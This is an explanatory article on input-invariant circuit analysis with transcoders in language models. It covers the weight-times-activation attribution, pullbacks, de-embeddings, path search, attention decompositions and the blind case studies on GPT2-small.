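# Input-invariant circuit analysis with transcoders: splitting feature attributions into weights and activations

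## Before April 2024: why the link between two features depended on the input

Input-invariant circuit analysis is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs. It explains how a language model computes its output in terms of features, internal units that each ideally respond to one recognisable pattern in text, such as Polish surnames. For any two features, it uses only the trained weights to calculate how strongly the earlier one drives the later one, so the result is the same for every input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) did this by replacing one kind of component, the MLP layer, with a wide and sparsely active network called a transcoder. They first described the method in April 2024. Before then, researchers could already measure how much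 one feature contributed to another on a particular sentence, but the answer changed from sentence to sentence because of the architecture of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

### What a transformer adds up

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector separately. GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, has 24 blocks with 16 heads each and uses a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token.

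Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite a token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so at any depth

vector = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

This running sum is the token's residual stream. Suppose a later component reads the stream by taking its dot product with a fixed vector f. Because the stream is a sum, this dot product splits exactly into one term per earlier component, which is the dot product of f with that component's output. Each term is called an attribution, the amount that the earlier component contributes to the later one.

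Attention heads mostly preserve this convenience. At token t, a head outputs

sum over source tokens s of: score(t, s) × W_OV x_s

Here x_s is the residual stream at token s. The head's QK circuit computes the attention score, which measures how strongly the head at t attends to s. The OV circuit, the matrix W_OV, determines what the head copies from s when it attends there. The scores depend on the input in a complicated way, but if an analyst holds them at their values for a given input, the rest of the head's computation is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

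The dependence on the input starts in the MLP layer. The layer multiplies the vector by one matrix to get the inputs of several thousand neurons (8,192 in GPT-Neo-1.3B), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with a negative input therefore passes nothing on, and whether its input is negative depends on everything else in the stream.

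Single neurons would be the obvious units for an explanation, but most of them seem to respond to many unrelated things (though *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found many transcoder features to be neurons in disguise). Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look for better units. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a few active features:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

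SAE(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc that gives the direction it reads, and a decoder vector, a column of W_dec that gives the direction it writes. Its activation, its entry in z(x), measures how strongly it fires. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − SAE(x)‖² plus a penalty λ‖z(x)‖₁, a constant times the sum of the activations, which pushes most activations to zero. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE applied to the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" might find one feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports.

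### One pair of features, many answers

An SAE feature that reads an MLP layer's output usually draws on many neurons at once, each with its own nonlinearity. A feature that reads the residual stream before the layer can affect the later feature through all of those neurons.

A standard estimate multiplies the earlier feature's activation z by the rate at which the later activation z' changes with it. With y for the MLP layer's output, the chain rule gives

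z (∂z'/∂z) = z (∂z'/∂y) (∂y/∂z)

While the later feature is active, the middle factor is just that feature's encoder vector, which doesn't depend on the input. The last factor does. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, one unit of the earlier feature raises each neuron's input by one, and the later feature adds the first neuron's output and subtracts the second's. The earlier feature's effect on the later one is then +1 when only the first neuron is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both are. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and which ones are active changes from token to token.

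Interventions have the same limit. In activation patching, a researcher overwrites a feature's activation with its value from another run and observes what changes downstream. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine that patching on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating some feature after the MLP layer. That result can't establish whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some texts where the Polish surname feature is active. Averaging over many inputs gives a single number that is specific to the chosen texts and doesn't measure how much the link mattered on any one of them.

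### Linear approximations and averages

Several groups tried to get round the MLP layer in the months before transcoders. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, started from the model's output. They took a quantity such as the model's score for "she" as the next word minus its score for "he", and carried it backwards through the weights. If the vector n picks out that difference and W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into word scores, then a head that writes directly to the output contributes in proportion to the dot product of its source token's vector with

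W_OVᵀ W_Uᵀ n

This method needs hardly any data, and it worked rather well for attention. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, three of the four heads with the longest such vectors were also among the four that mattered most in patching experiments. Along one path, the direction for "she" against "he" nearly matched the direction for nurse, teacher and secretary against programmer, engineer and doctor, with a cosine similarity of 0.966 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Dunefsky and Cohan inferred that the model uses the same gender information for both predictions.

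However, the method replaces an MLP layer with its gradient at a chosen point x₀, which describes the layer well only near x₀. It also leaves out the QK circuits, and it starts from an output the researcher picked, so it doesn't produce a general map of links between features.

Early in 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski, Rajamanoharan and Nanda applied the same idea to SAE features in one- and two-layer models in *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization*. They took the gradient of a feature's score on one token where it fired and treated that gradient as a fixed direction in the residual stream. The dot product of this direction with each token's embedding suggested which tokens should make the feature fire. The method found a Hindi character that fired a feature that had seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark.

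They also tested how much the direction depends on the input at which the gradient is taken, using 48 inputs spread over one feature's activation range. The gradients had a mean cosine similarity of 0.70 among the 24 inputs that activated the feature most, but only 0.11 between those and the other 24. In another test on the same feature, the linear approximation predicted the effect of adding earlier features very well on a text that activated the feature strongly, and not at all on one that did not. For a different feature, the approximation implied that attention was irrelevant, but an experiment that removed attention's contribution showed that it mattered.

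So linearisation can explain why a feature fired when it did. It is weak at explaining why the later feature did not fire on a text, which is what the surname questions are about.

*Finding Sparse Linear Connections Between Features in LLMs* used gradient descent to learn a sparse set of links between SAE features before and after an MLP layer in Pythia-70M. A large fraction of the later features were close to linear functions of the earlier ones, despite the layer's nonlinearity. Fixed linear links can describe how those features depend on the earlier ones, but they can't do so for the rest.

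The most developed of these approaches replaced fixed links with effects measured on data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They then estimated how much a behaviour would change if each feature took a different value, using a gradient or, for better accuracy, gradients at ten points between the two values. They estimated the links between features in a similar way, averaged over a set of examples, and kept the features and links whose effects exceeded a threshold. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes (features plus terms for the SAEs' errors) accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The circuits also helped improve a profession classifier trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly.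 Deleting features that a person judged irrelevant raised its accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. But every link in such a circuit is measured on the examples supplied, and the method doesn't give the link's strength on other texts.

### The transcoder

A transcoder keeps the form of an SAE and changes what it has to predict. Given the input x of an MLP layer, it computes

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

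TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term trains the transcoder to match the MLP layer's output, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. The second term is the same sparsity penalty as before, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. A transcoder usually has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions.

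An SAE trained on the MLP layer's output reads and writes after the layer, so the layer's thousands of neurons are still between its features and everything earlier. A transcoder feature reads from the stream before the layer and writes to it after, and the only nonlinearity in between is the feature's own ReLU, which either passes the feature's value unchanged or sets it to zero. An attribution can therefore be split into a fixed weight and an activation. The drawback is that the analysis now describes the transcoder, and applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP layer faithfully.

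Dunefsky and colleagues credit two earlier versions of the transcoder. Li, Marks and Mueller included "MLP stretchers" in a code repository in 2023. In January 2024, Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah proposed "predicting future activations" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. One of their three variants predicts an MLP layer's output from the residual stream before it, which is essentially what a transcoder does. They already recognized the main advantage, which is that the input weights combine directly with the outputs of earlier layers, and the output weights with the inputs of later ones. They could not yet say whether the features were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE.

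### Whether transcoders cost anything

That comparison mattered because clean links between features are of little use if the features can't be interpreted. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which it came from. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, too small a difference to favor either with samples of 50. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context.

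They also replaced an MLP layer's output in GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B with the output of transcoders and SAEs of varying sparsity, and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token. For a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. A serious reservation is that, for lack of computing power, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed or reversed the gap.

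Later results for transcoders are mixed on accuracy and more favourable on readability. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then tested how well the explanation predicted where the feature fires. On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, transcoders scored 85.4% on one version of this test and SAEs 74.6%. But swapping transcoders into the model raised its loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for SAEs. With 64 features active, the increases were 1.46% and 0.79%. Paulo and colleagues then added a linear map from the layer's input to its output. This version, called a skip transcoder, raised the loss by 0.73% with 32 features active and 0.59% with 64, without making the features less readable.

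Elsewhere, the ranking depends on the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the team behind Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, reported that transcoders were strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders comparable or modestly better in all six configurations it tested on an image generator.

None of these tests could compare the learned features with the true ones, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a small model in which exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons fire in each MLP layer at each token, and checked how well the two methods recovered the vectors those neurons write. The closest matches to the true vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.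 The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower. The set-up favored transcoders, because the layer they imitated was also wide and sparse, with the same number of units. An average similarity of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between the learned and true vectors, and any link strength computed from the learned vectors inherits that error.

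## The 2024 method: a weight term times an activation term

With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, a short product gives the amount that an earlier feature contributes to a later one on the same token:

z(x) × (f_dec · f_enc)

Here z(x) is the earlier feature's activation, f_dec is its decoder vector, and f_enc is the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the weight term, which stays the same for every input.

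### Deriving the formula

Dunefsky and colleagues start from the later feature's activation,

ReLU(f_enc · x + b)

where x is the residual stream just before the later MLP layer and b is the feature's bias, a learned constant. They assume that the feature is active on the token in question, in which case the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. They also set the bias aside, since it is the same on every text. That leaves f_enc · x.

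Because the stream is a sum, an earlier MLP layer's share of this dot product is exactly f_enc · MLP(x_earlier), where x_earlier is the stream that the earlier layer read. The next step replaces the MLP layer with its transcoder, whose output is a sum of decoder vectors scaled by activations:

f_enc · MLP(x_earlier) ≈ Σ_j z_j(x_earlier) (f_dec,j · f_enc) + f_enc · b_dec

Each term of the sum corresponds to one earlier feature j, and the last term is a constant. The equality is approximate because of the transcoder's error.

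This attribution is still input times gradient, as in the standard estimate for SAE features, but the gradient along the direct path is a constant, f_dec · f_enc, whenever the later feature is active.

The two factors can disagree, as in this invented example with a residual stream of three numbers. The later feature's encoder vector is (1, 0.5, 0), and three earlier features have the following values on some token.

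| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Weight term | Activation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | (0, 3, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

C has the largest weight term but contributes nothing on this input because it is inactive. On an input where C's activation was 3, it would contribute 12, more than A and B together contribute here. An analyst who looked only at the attributions for this input would not learn that C can matter on other inputs.

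To answer the question about English surnames, an analyst checks whether another feature could also drive the later one by looking up its weight term. This term gives the other feature's contribution to the later feature's input per unit of activation. Whether the later feature fires also depends on its bias and on the contributions of all other components. If its bias were −10, for example, the 9 units from A and B would not be enough to activate it. Any component that wrote against its encoder vector would also reduce its input.

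### LayerNorm and the size of the effect

The derivation leaves out LayerNorm, which precedes every attention and MLP layer in the models that Dunefsky and colleagues study. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so the later feature reads the stream divided by a number that depends on the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this number as a constant, which they estimate on the input at hand by comparing the vector's length before and after the LayerNorm. Dunefsky and Cohan had earlier given theoretical and empirical reasons to think this approximation is reasonable.

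The weight term is therefore input-invariant only up to a scale. For one feature on one token, the scale multiplies all direct contributions equally, so their ranking doesn't change. If it halves every contribution in the example, A contributes 3 and B contributes 1.5, so A still contributes twice as much. But the scale doesn't apply to the feature's bias, so the same earlier activations can fire the feature on one token and be too weak to fire it on another. Contributions from other tokens also pass through a LayerNorm at those tokens, with a different scale, so their size relative to the direct contributions changes from input to input.

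### Features on other tokens

A feature can only affect a later token through an attention head. If a head at token t attends to a source token s, the contribution of s through that head to the later feature is

score(t, s) × ((W_OVᵀ f_enc) · x_s)

This is the dot product of f_enc and the part of the head's output that comes from s, with the matrix W_OV moved to the other side.

The vector W_OVᵀ f_enc plays the same role as an encoder vector. It is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and its dot product with the source token's stream measures how much of the relevant information the head can pick up there. Since x_s is also a sum, the contribution splits again. An earlier feature that is active on token s contributes

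score(t, s) × z(x_s) × (f_dec · (W_OVᵀ f_enc))

The last factor again contains only trained weights. The input now enters through two numbers, the attention score and the activation.

Suppose a head in the invented example copies the third component of a source token's vector into the first component at the destination. Then W_OVᵀ f_enc is (0, 0, 1), and the weight terms through this head are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, even though C has the strongest direct link to the later feature. If A has an activation of 3 on the source token and the attention score is 0.5, A contributes 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5 through this head.

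A pair of features has a separate weight term for each route between them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of head paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. In GPT2-small, eight attention layers lie between the layer 0 and layer 8 transcoders (counting layers from 0), and each has 12 heads. A route can skip each of those layers or pass through any one of its heads, so there are 13⁸, or about 816 million, possible routes.

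One way to avoid listing the routes is to add them all up for a given prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic do this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the output of every later MLP layer. They describe the logic of their graphs as essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, with each link equal to an activation times a weight. However, their weight is a sum over all routes and includes the prompt's attention scores and normalisation factors, so it is constant only within that prompt. In the 2024 method, the direct weight term and the weight term through a single named head are the same for any prompt, up to the LayerNorm scale.

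### Reading a feature down to vocabulary tokens

A pullback is the list of weight terms from every feature of an earlier transcoder to one later feature. It equals W_decᵀ f_enc for the direct route and W_decᵀ W_OVᵀ f_enc for the route through an attention head.

A de-embedding is the same calculation with the model's vocabulary in place of a transcoder:

W_Eᵀ f_enc

W_E is the embedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary token, so the result has one score for each of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT2-small. Each score is the direct effect of its token's embedding on the feature. For one layer 0 feature, the tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded, without using any text, that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

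This works best in layer 0, where features tend to respond to single tokens. By layer 6 or 8, many heads and MLP layers have added to the stream, and the embedding's direct effect is only a small part of what may activate a feature. For a later feature, the analyst therefore first uses the pullback to find the layer 0 features with the largest weight terms to it, then uses their de-embeddings to see which tokens they respond to.

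In GPT2-small, the largest weight terms for feature 21046 of the layer 6 transcoder, or tc6[21046], come from tc0[16382] and tc0[5468]. The top tokens for tc0[16382] include "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz", and those for tc0[5468] include "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston". So tc6[21046] looks like a general surname feature.

The two steps also work through an attention head. Dunefsky and colleagues used them to find which two-digit numbers drive a layer 10 feature through one head in layer 9. They took the ten layer 0 features with the largest weight terms along that path, then summed each number's de-embedding scores over those features, weighting each score by the feature's weight term.

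This calculation ignores the ReLU between the two steps. A token with a positive de-embedding score may still fail to activate the layer 0 feature if the feature's bias is low enough. The calculation also omits what the layer 0 attention heads bring in from other tokens and what the layers in between add. The result is best treated as a hypothesis about the feature.

### Searching for a circuit on one input

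Weight terms and activations together show which features directly drive a given feature on a given input. To build a circuit, the analyst has to repeat this analysis for each of those features.

In the invented example, A contributes 6 to the later feature, and the analyst wants to trace that 6 to earlier components. A's activation, again leaving out the bias, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream it reads. Multiplying the encoder vector by the weight term, 2, gives a new vector whose dot product with the stream is 6. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so the new vector's dot product with any one output is that component's share of the 6.

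In general, if f' is the vector for the current end of a path and the next node is a transcoder feature, the new vector is

f = (f' · f_dec) f_enc

where f_dec and f_enc both belong to the feature that has just joined the path. If the next node is an attention head reading from token s, the new vector is

f = score(t, s) × W_OVᵀ f'

The method also applies the appropriate LayerNorm constant to each new vector. The search starts with a path containing only the target feature and repeats the following steps L times.

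1. For each current path, compute the attribution of every possible extension: every feature in every earlier transcoder on that token, every earlier head with every source token it can read, and the token's embedding.
2. Keep the N extensions of each path with the highest attributions.
3. Pool the extended paths and keep only the N with the highest attributions at their earliest nodes.

The search returns the surviving paths of every length. It is greedy and never goes back to a path it has dropped, so it can miss a chain whose early links look weak. Ranking by the highest attribution also favours components that increase the feature's activation. The search therefore tends to drop inputs that suppress the feature, which limits its use for explaining why a feature stayed inactive.

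A second algorithm merges the paths into a graph without counting any contribution twice. Suppose the search returns two paths to the target, one from X through A and one from Y through A. Both include A's contribution of 6, so adding up the paths would count it as 12. The algorithm therefore records each initial segment of a path, starting from the target, and counts it only once. If A also reaches the target through another feature, D, that is a different segment, and the algorithm adds its attribution to A's total.

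If the transcoders were perfect and the graph included every path, each node's attribution would equal the sum of its incoming links. In practice something is always missing, so Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes for the shortfall, as Marks and colleagues had done in their SAE circuits. For example, if a feature's input were 12 units and the components in the graph accounted for 10.5, an error node would represent the remaining 1.5.

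Researchers have since used these methods well outside their original setting. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the OV attributions and the path search to models of cell data. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes attributions between transcoder features in Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text.

### A parallel pipeline from Fudan University

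In May 2024, a second group, Ge, Zhu and colleagues, published much the same factoring in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They trained transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs. They observed that the factor linking an upstream feature to a transcoder feature "remains constant across inputs" and called this edge invariance. They inferred that if a feature's main contributor fires again on a new input, the feature can largely be expected to fire again too, unless new features with negative links to it have also become active.

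Negative links can matter a lot. In one example, a layer 1 feature that fires inside square brackets gets most of its input from an opening-bracket feature in layer 0. At three positions in a string of nested brackets, the opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of the later feature's activation. The 314.2% came just after an inner bracket had closed, where a closing-bracket feature was reducing the activation.

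Ge and colleagues replaced greedy path search with a method called Hierarchical Attribution, which runs a single backward pass from the target and stops the gradient at any node whose attribution falls below a threshold. Other methods prune only after the backward pass is complete, so a node's score can include effects that pass through nodes missing from the final graph. They compared the two approaches on 20 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the model should predict "Mary". Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the model's output for a given number of nodes.

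They made less use of the invariance than Dunefsky and colleagues did. Their circuits describe particular inputs and might not generalise, which they list as a limitation. Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted the weight terms on their own, as claims about the model on any input.

### Why a head attends where it does

Both groups hold the attention scores fixed when they trace contributions through a head. An earlier feature can also change the score itself, by changing the query at one token or the key at another, and this effect is highly nonlinear. Dunefsky and colleagues leave this effect out, but argue that the OV circuit is still very informative because it determines what information the head moves from each token.

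For some behaviours that isn't enough. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their graph linked features for "Sally" on the earlier token directly to the output "Sally". It didn't show why the heads attended to that token, which is the interesting part. They found many cases like this, in which the graphs were "essentially useless".

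The factoring can be extended to attention scores, at a price. Before the softmax (the step that turns a head's raw scores into shares that add up to one), the score is a product of the two tokens' residual streams with a fixed matrix in between. Ge and colleagues wrote it as a sum over pairs of features:

raw score(t, s) = Σ_p Σ_q z_p(x_t) × (d_pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_q) × z_q(x_s)

Here d_p and d_q are decoder vectors, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices of the head's QK circuit. The middle factor is input-invariant, like a weight term, but it now applies to a pair of features that interact in one head. With 24,576 features on each side, as in one of their dictionaries, there are about 604 million pairs per head.

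Kamath and colleagues used this decomposition on the "Aunt Sally" text. Part of the reason the relevant heads attended to the earlier "Sally" was that features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active there, and the heads' queries matched them. When they removed those features from the heads' keys at that token, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. But the decomposition explains raw attention scores, and the softmax makes tokens compete, so a full explanation also has to cover why the head attended less to the other tokens. To keep the number of head paths manageable, they also switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream, and so lost the linear links through MLP layers.

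Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do account for the softmax, and they work on the original model without any replacement layers. Their method, ACC++, splits each head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for each of the two tokens. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method estimates how much each signal raises the final attention share and removes the strongest ones, one after another, until the share falls below a threshold. The removed signals are its explanation of why the head attended there. (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also look for interpretable directions in this space, by a different route.)

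On sentences of the "Mary and John" type, ACC++ circuits in GPT-2 Small had 85 nodes and 154 links on average, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since Franco and colleagues intend it only to separate signal from noise.

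ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it does not trace which earlier components caused the layer to write that signal. The transcoder method is strongest at this kind of tracing.

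## The 2024 tests: identifying features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their method by trying to work out what nine transcoder features respond to, without reading any text that activates them. They picked the features at random from layer 8 of GPT2-small and call each attempt a blind case study.

### Why they worked blind

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate it most. Analysts who do this before tracing the feature's circuit already have an answer in mind, so they may follow only the links that fit it and miss others that show something new about the feature. If the method is faulty and produces links unrelated to the feature, they may ignore those as well and overrate the method.

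To avoid this confirmation bias, Dunefsky and colleagues followed three rules:

1. The analyst may not see the tokens of any prompt, and refers to prompts and tokens only by their number in the dataset.
2. The analyst may compute activations and circuits on those prompts, as long as the tokens stay hidden.
3. The analyst may use anything that doesn't depend on the input, including pullbacks and de-embeddings.

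### A feature for semicolons in citations

Dunefsky and colleagues studied tc8[355] in the most detail. Eleven of the first 12,800 prompts in the dataset activated this feature above 11. They started with example 5701, where its activation is 11.91 at token 37. Their path search traced this activation to token 37 itself and several earlier tokens.

| Token | Contributing features | Top vocabulary tokens for those features | Inference |
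|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | tc0[16632], tc0[9188], tc6[11831] | variants of ";" | semicolon |
| 36 | tc0[13196] | 1973, 1971, 1967, 1966 | year |
| 35 | tc6[21046] | "kowski", "chenko", "Burnett", "Hawkins" | surname |
| 31 | tc0[10109] | "(" | open parenthesis |

Finding which features contributed, and at which tokens, required activations. The weights then showed what each feature responds to. A de-embedding was enough for the layer 0 features, but the two layer 6 features also needed a pullback. For tc6[11831], the largest weight terms came from the same two semicolon features.

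The clues suggested an open parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, so Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that tc8[355] fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt again showed contributions from features for a semicolon, an open parenthesis and a year, as well as from a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".

They then looked at the texts. The strongest activations came from citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in example 5701, and none of the top examples was unrelated. Some weaker activations came from semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, which the guess didn't cover.

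The analysts had also missed the comma before the year, taking it for part of a surname. The search had found layer 0 features for "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34, which puts the comma of "(Poeck, 1969;" at token 35. The surname feature was apparently active on that comma. The mistake was harmless because the comma barely affects tc8[355], whose activation was 12.48 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.13 on the same text without the comma.

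### The restricted studies

The features for "P" and "ck" point to a weakness in the rules, which are meant to keep the analyst from knowing the prompt. Layer 0 features mostly respond to single tokens, so an analyst can nearly reconstruct the prompt from a list of the active ones and their de-embeddings.

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also ran restricted studies, which barred all input-dependent information about layer 0 features. The analyst could still look up which layer 0 features have large weight terms to a later feature, but not whether those features were active on the prompt.

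The study of tc8[6569] shows how much can be learned about a feature without seeing the text. On one prompt, the top contributor at the current token was a layer 7 feature, whose strongest links from layer 0 came from features for "interview", "interviewed" and words like "Transcript". Two tokens earlier, the pullback through a layer 2 head led to features for "In". One token before that, a pullback through a layer 4 head led to "allegations", "allegedly" and "reportedly", and an active layer 2 feature had strong links from features for "said". Two more prompts gave similar results, though one had "told" in place of "said". The researchers guessed that the feature fires on phrases like "said in an interview", and its top examples confirmed this.

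The same approach failed on tc8[479]. On the first prompt, most of the contributions came through attention heads from many earlier tokens. One active feature had strong links from "estimated" and "estimate". But a pullback through two heads in a row gave "spree", "havoc" and "frenzy" alongside "amounts" and "massive", a result the analysts found inconclusive. Another pullback gave "total", "comparable" and "averaging". On the second prompt, a pullback through a single head gave "airport", "total" and "resulted". The third prompt seemed to end in "estimated yearly revenue", preceded by "with a".

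They guessed that the feature fires on phrases like "with a total estimated". This fitted several of the strongest examples, but many of the weaker ones looked different. tc8[479] is a local context feature, which responds to the kind of passage around a token (here, economic statistics) and not to a particular phrase. Dunefsky and colleagues remark that they might have inferred this from the heavy involvement of attention heads. They also note that pullbacks through attention tended to be harder to interpret in other studies.

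### All nine outcomes

| Feature | Study | Guess | What the feature responds to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tc8[355] | ordinary | semicolons in academic citations | the same | success |
| tc8[1447] | restricted | the single token "All" | the same | success |
| tc8[6569] | restricted | "told/said in an interview" | the same | success |
| tc8[4911] | restricted | "though" or "although" at the start of a clause | the same | success |
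| tc8[6414] | restricted | largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | the same | success |
| tc8[235] | ordinary | past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | forms of "caught" | mostly a success |
| tc8[2725] | restricted | not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | not offering or providing things, in general | mostly a success |
| tc8[479] | restricted | phrases like "with a total estimated" | local context | failure |
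| tc8[9030] | restricted | "biology" as a subject of study | scientific subjects such as chemistry, psychology, biology and economics | failure |

The list has two ordinary and seven restricted studies, although the paper's main text says six of eight were restricted. Both failures were restricted studies. The five successes include tc8[6414], which the analysts correctly predicted would be hard to interpret, so they fully identified a clear pattern in only four cases.

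These results show that the method can work, but nine features from one layer of one small model are too few to give a reliable success rate. Dunefsky and colleagues also graded their own guesses, and they knew each guess when they read the texts, so the bias they had kept out of the circuit analysis could have affected the grading. Some of their verdicts are debatable. They counted "biology", which was too narrow, as a failure, but counted "synonyms of to catch", which was too broad, as mostly a success.

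They also reported no baseline, such as a comparable attempt using SAE features and gradients, so it is hard to tell how much the constant weight terms contributed. They chose prompts on which the feature fired strongly and checked their guesses mainly against its strongest activations. The studies therefore provide little evidence about when a feature stays inactive, which was half of the question about surnames that motivated the method.

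### Predicting a later year

In a different kind of test, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that the layer 10 MLP is important to this behaviour and had studied its neurons.

The path search on a single prompt agreed with them. It gave high attributions to layer 10 transcoder features, which received their input from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9. Dunefsky and colleagues then ran 100 versions of the prompt, one for each two-digit number YY in "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", and selected the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across them.

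For these features, they looked up the largest weight terms from layer 0 through that head. The top-ranked layer 0 features had two-digit numbers among their own top tokens. This is good evidence that weight terms can be informative without activations, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. However, the researchers had used activations to choose the head and the layer 10 features.

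The weights also suggest how the layer produces its answer. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each feature directly raises or lowers the model's score for every two-digit number. Each of the three features that varied most raises the scores of years later than the numbers that activate it most strongly, and lowers the scores of earlier years. The layer may therefore work, at least approximately, through a small set of features that each fire on a range of years and promote the years after it.

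To compare features with neurons, they ranked both by how much their activations varied, kept the top k, and set the rest to zero. They measured performance as the total probability of the years after YY minus the total probability of YY and the years before it, averaged over the 100 prompts. When they kept fewer than 24 units, transcoder features outperformed neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance.

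Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, tc10[5315], which raises the scores of all two-digit numbers about equally. They also plotted the results without this feature, but identified it only after seeing the drop. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. The comparison with neurons may have favoured transcoder features, since sparse features are usually zero and ordinary neurons are not.

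Neurons compare more favorably with transcoders in later work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons on each token in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with transcoders, although the layer's output was less accurate. The paper also examined addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which earlier research had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. The only transcoder features with strong effects on the answer were near copies of those neurons, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a transcoder can give a short description of a calculation partly because it has copied the neurons that perform it.

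### Whether the weights describe the model

A more basic objection to all these results is that the weight terms come from the transcoders, so a weight term could be the same for every input and still describe a link that the model doesn't have.

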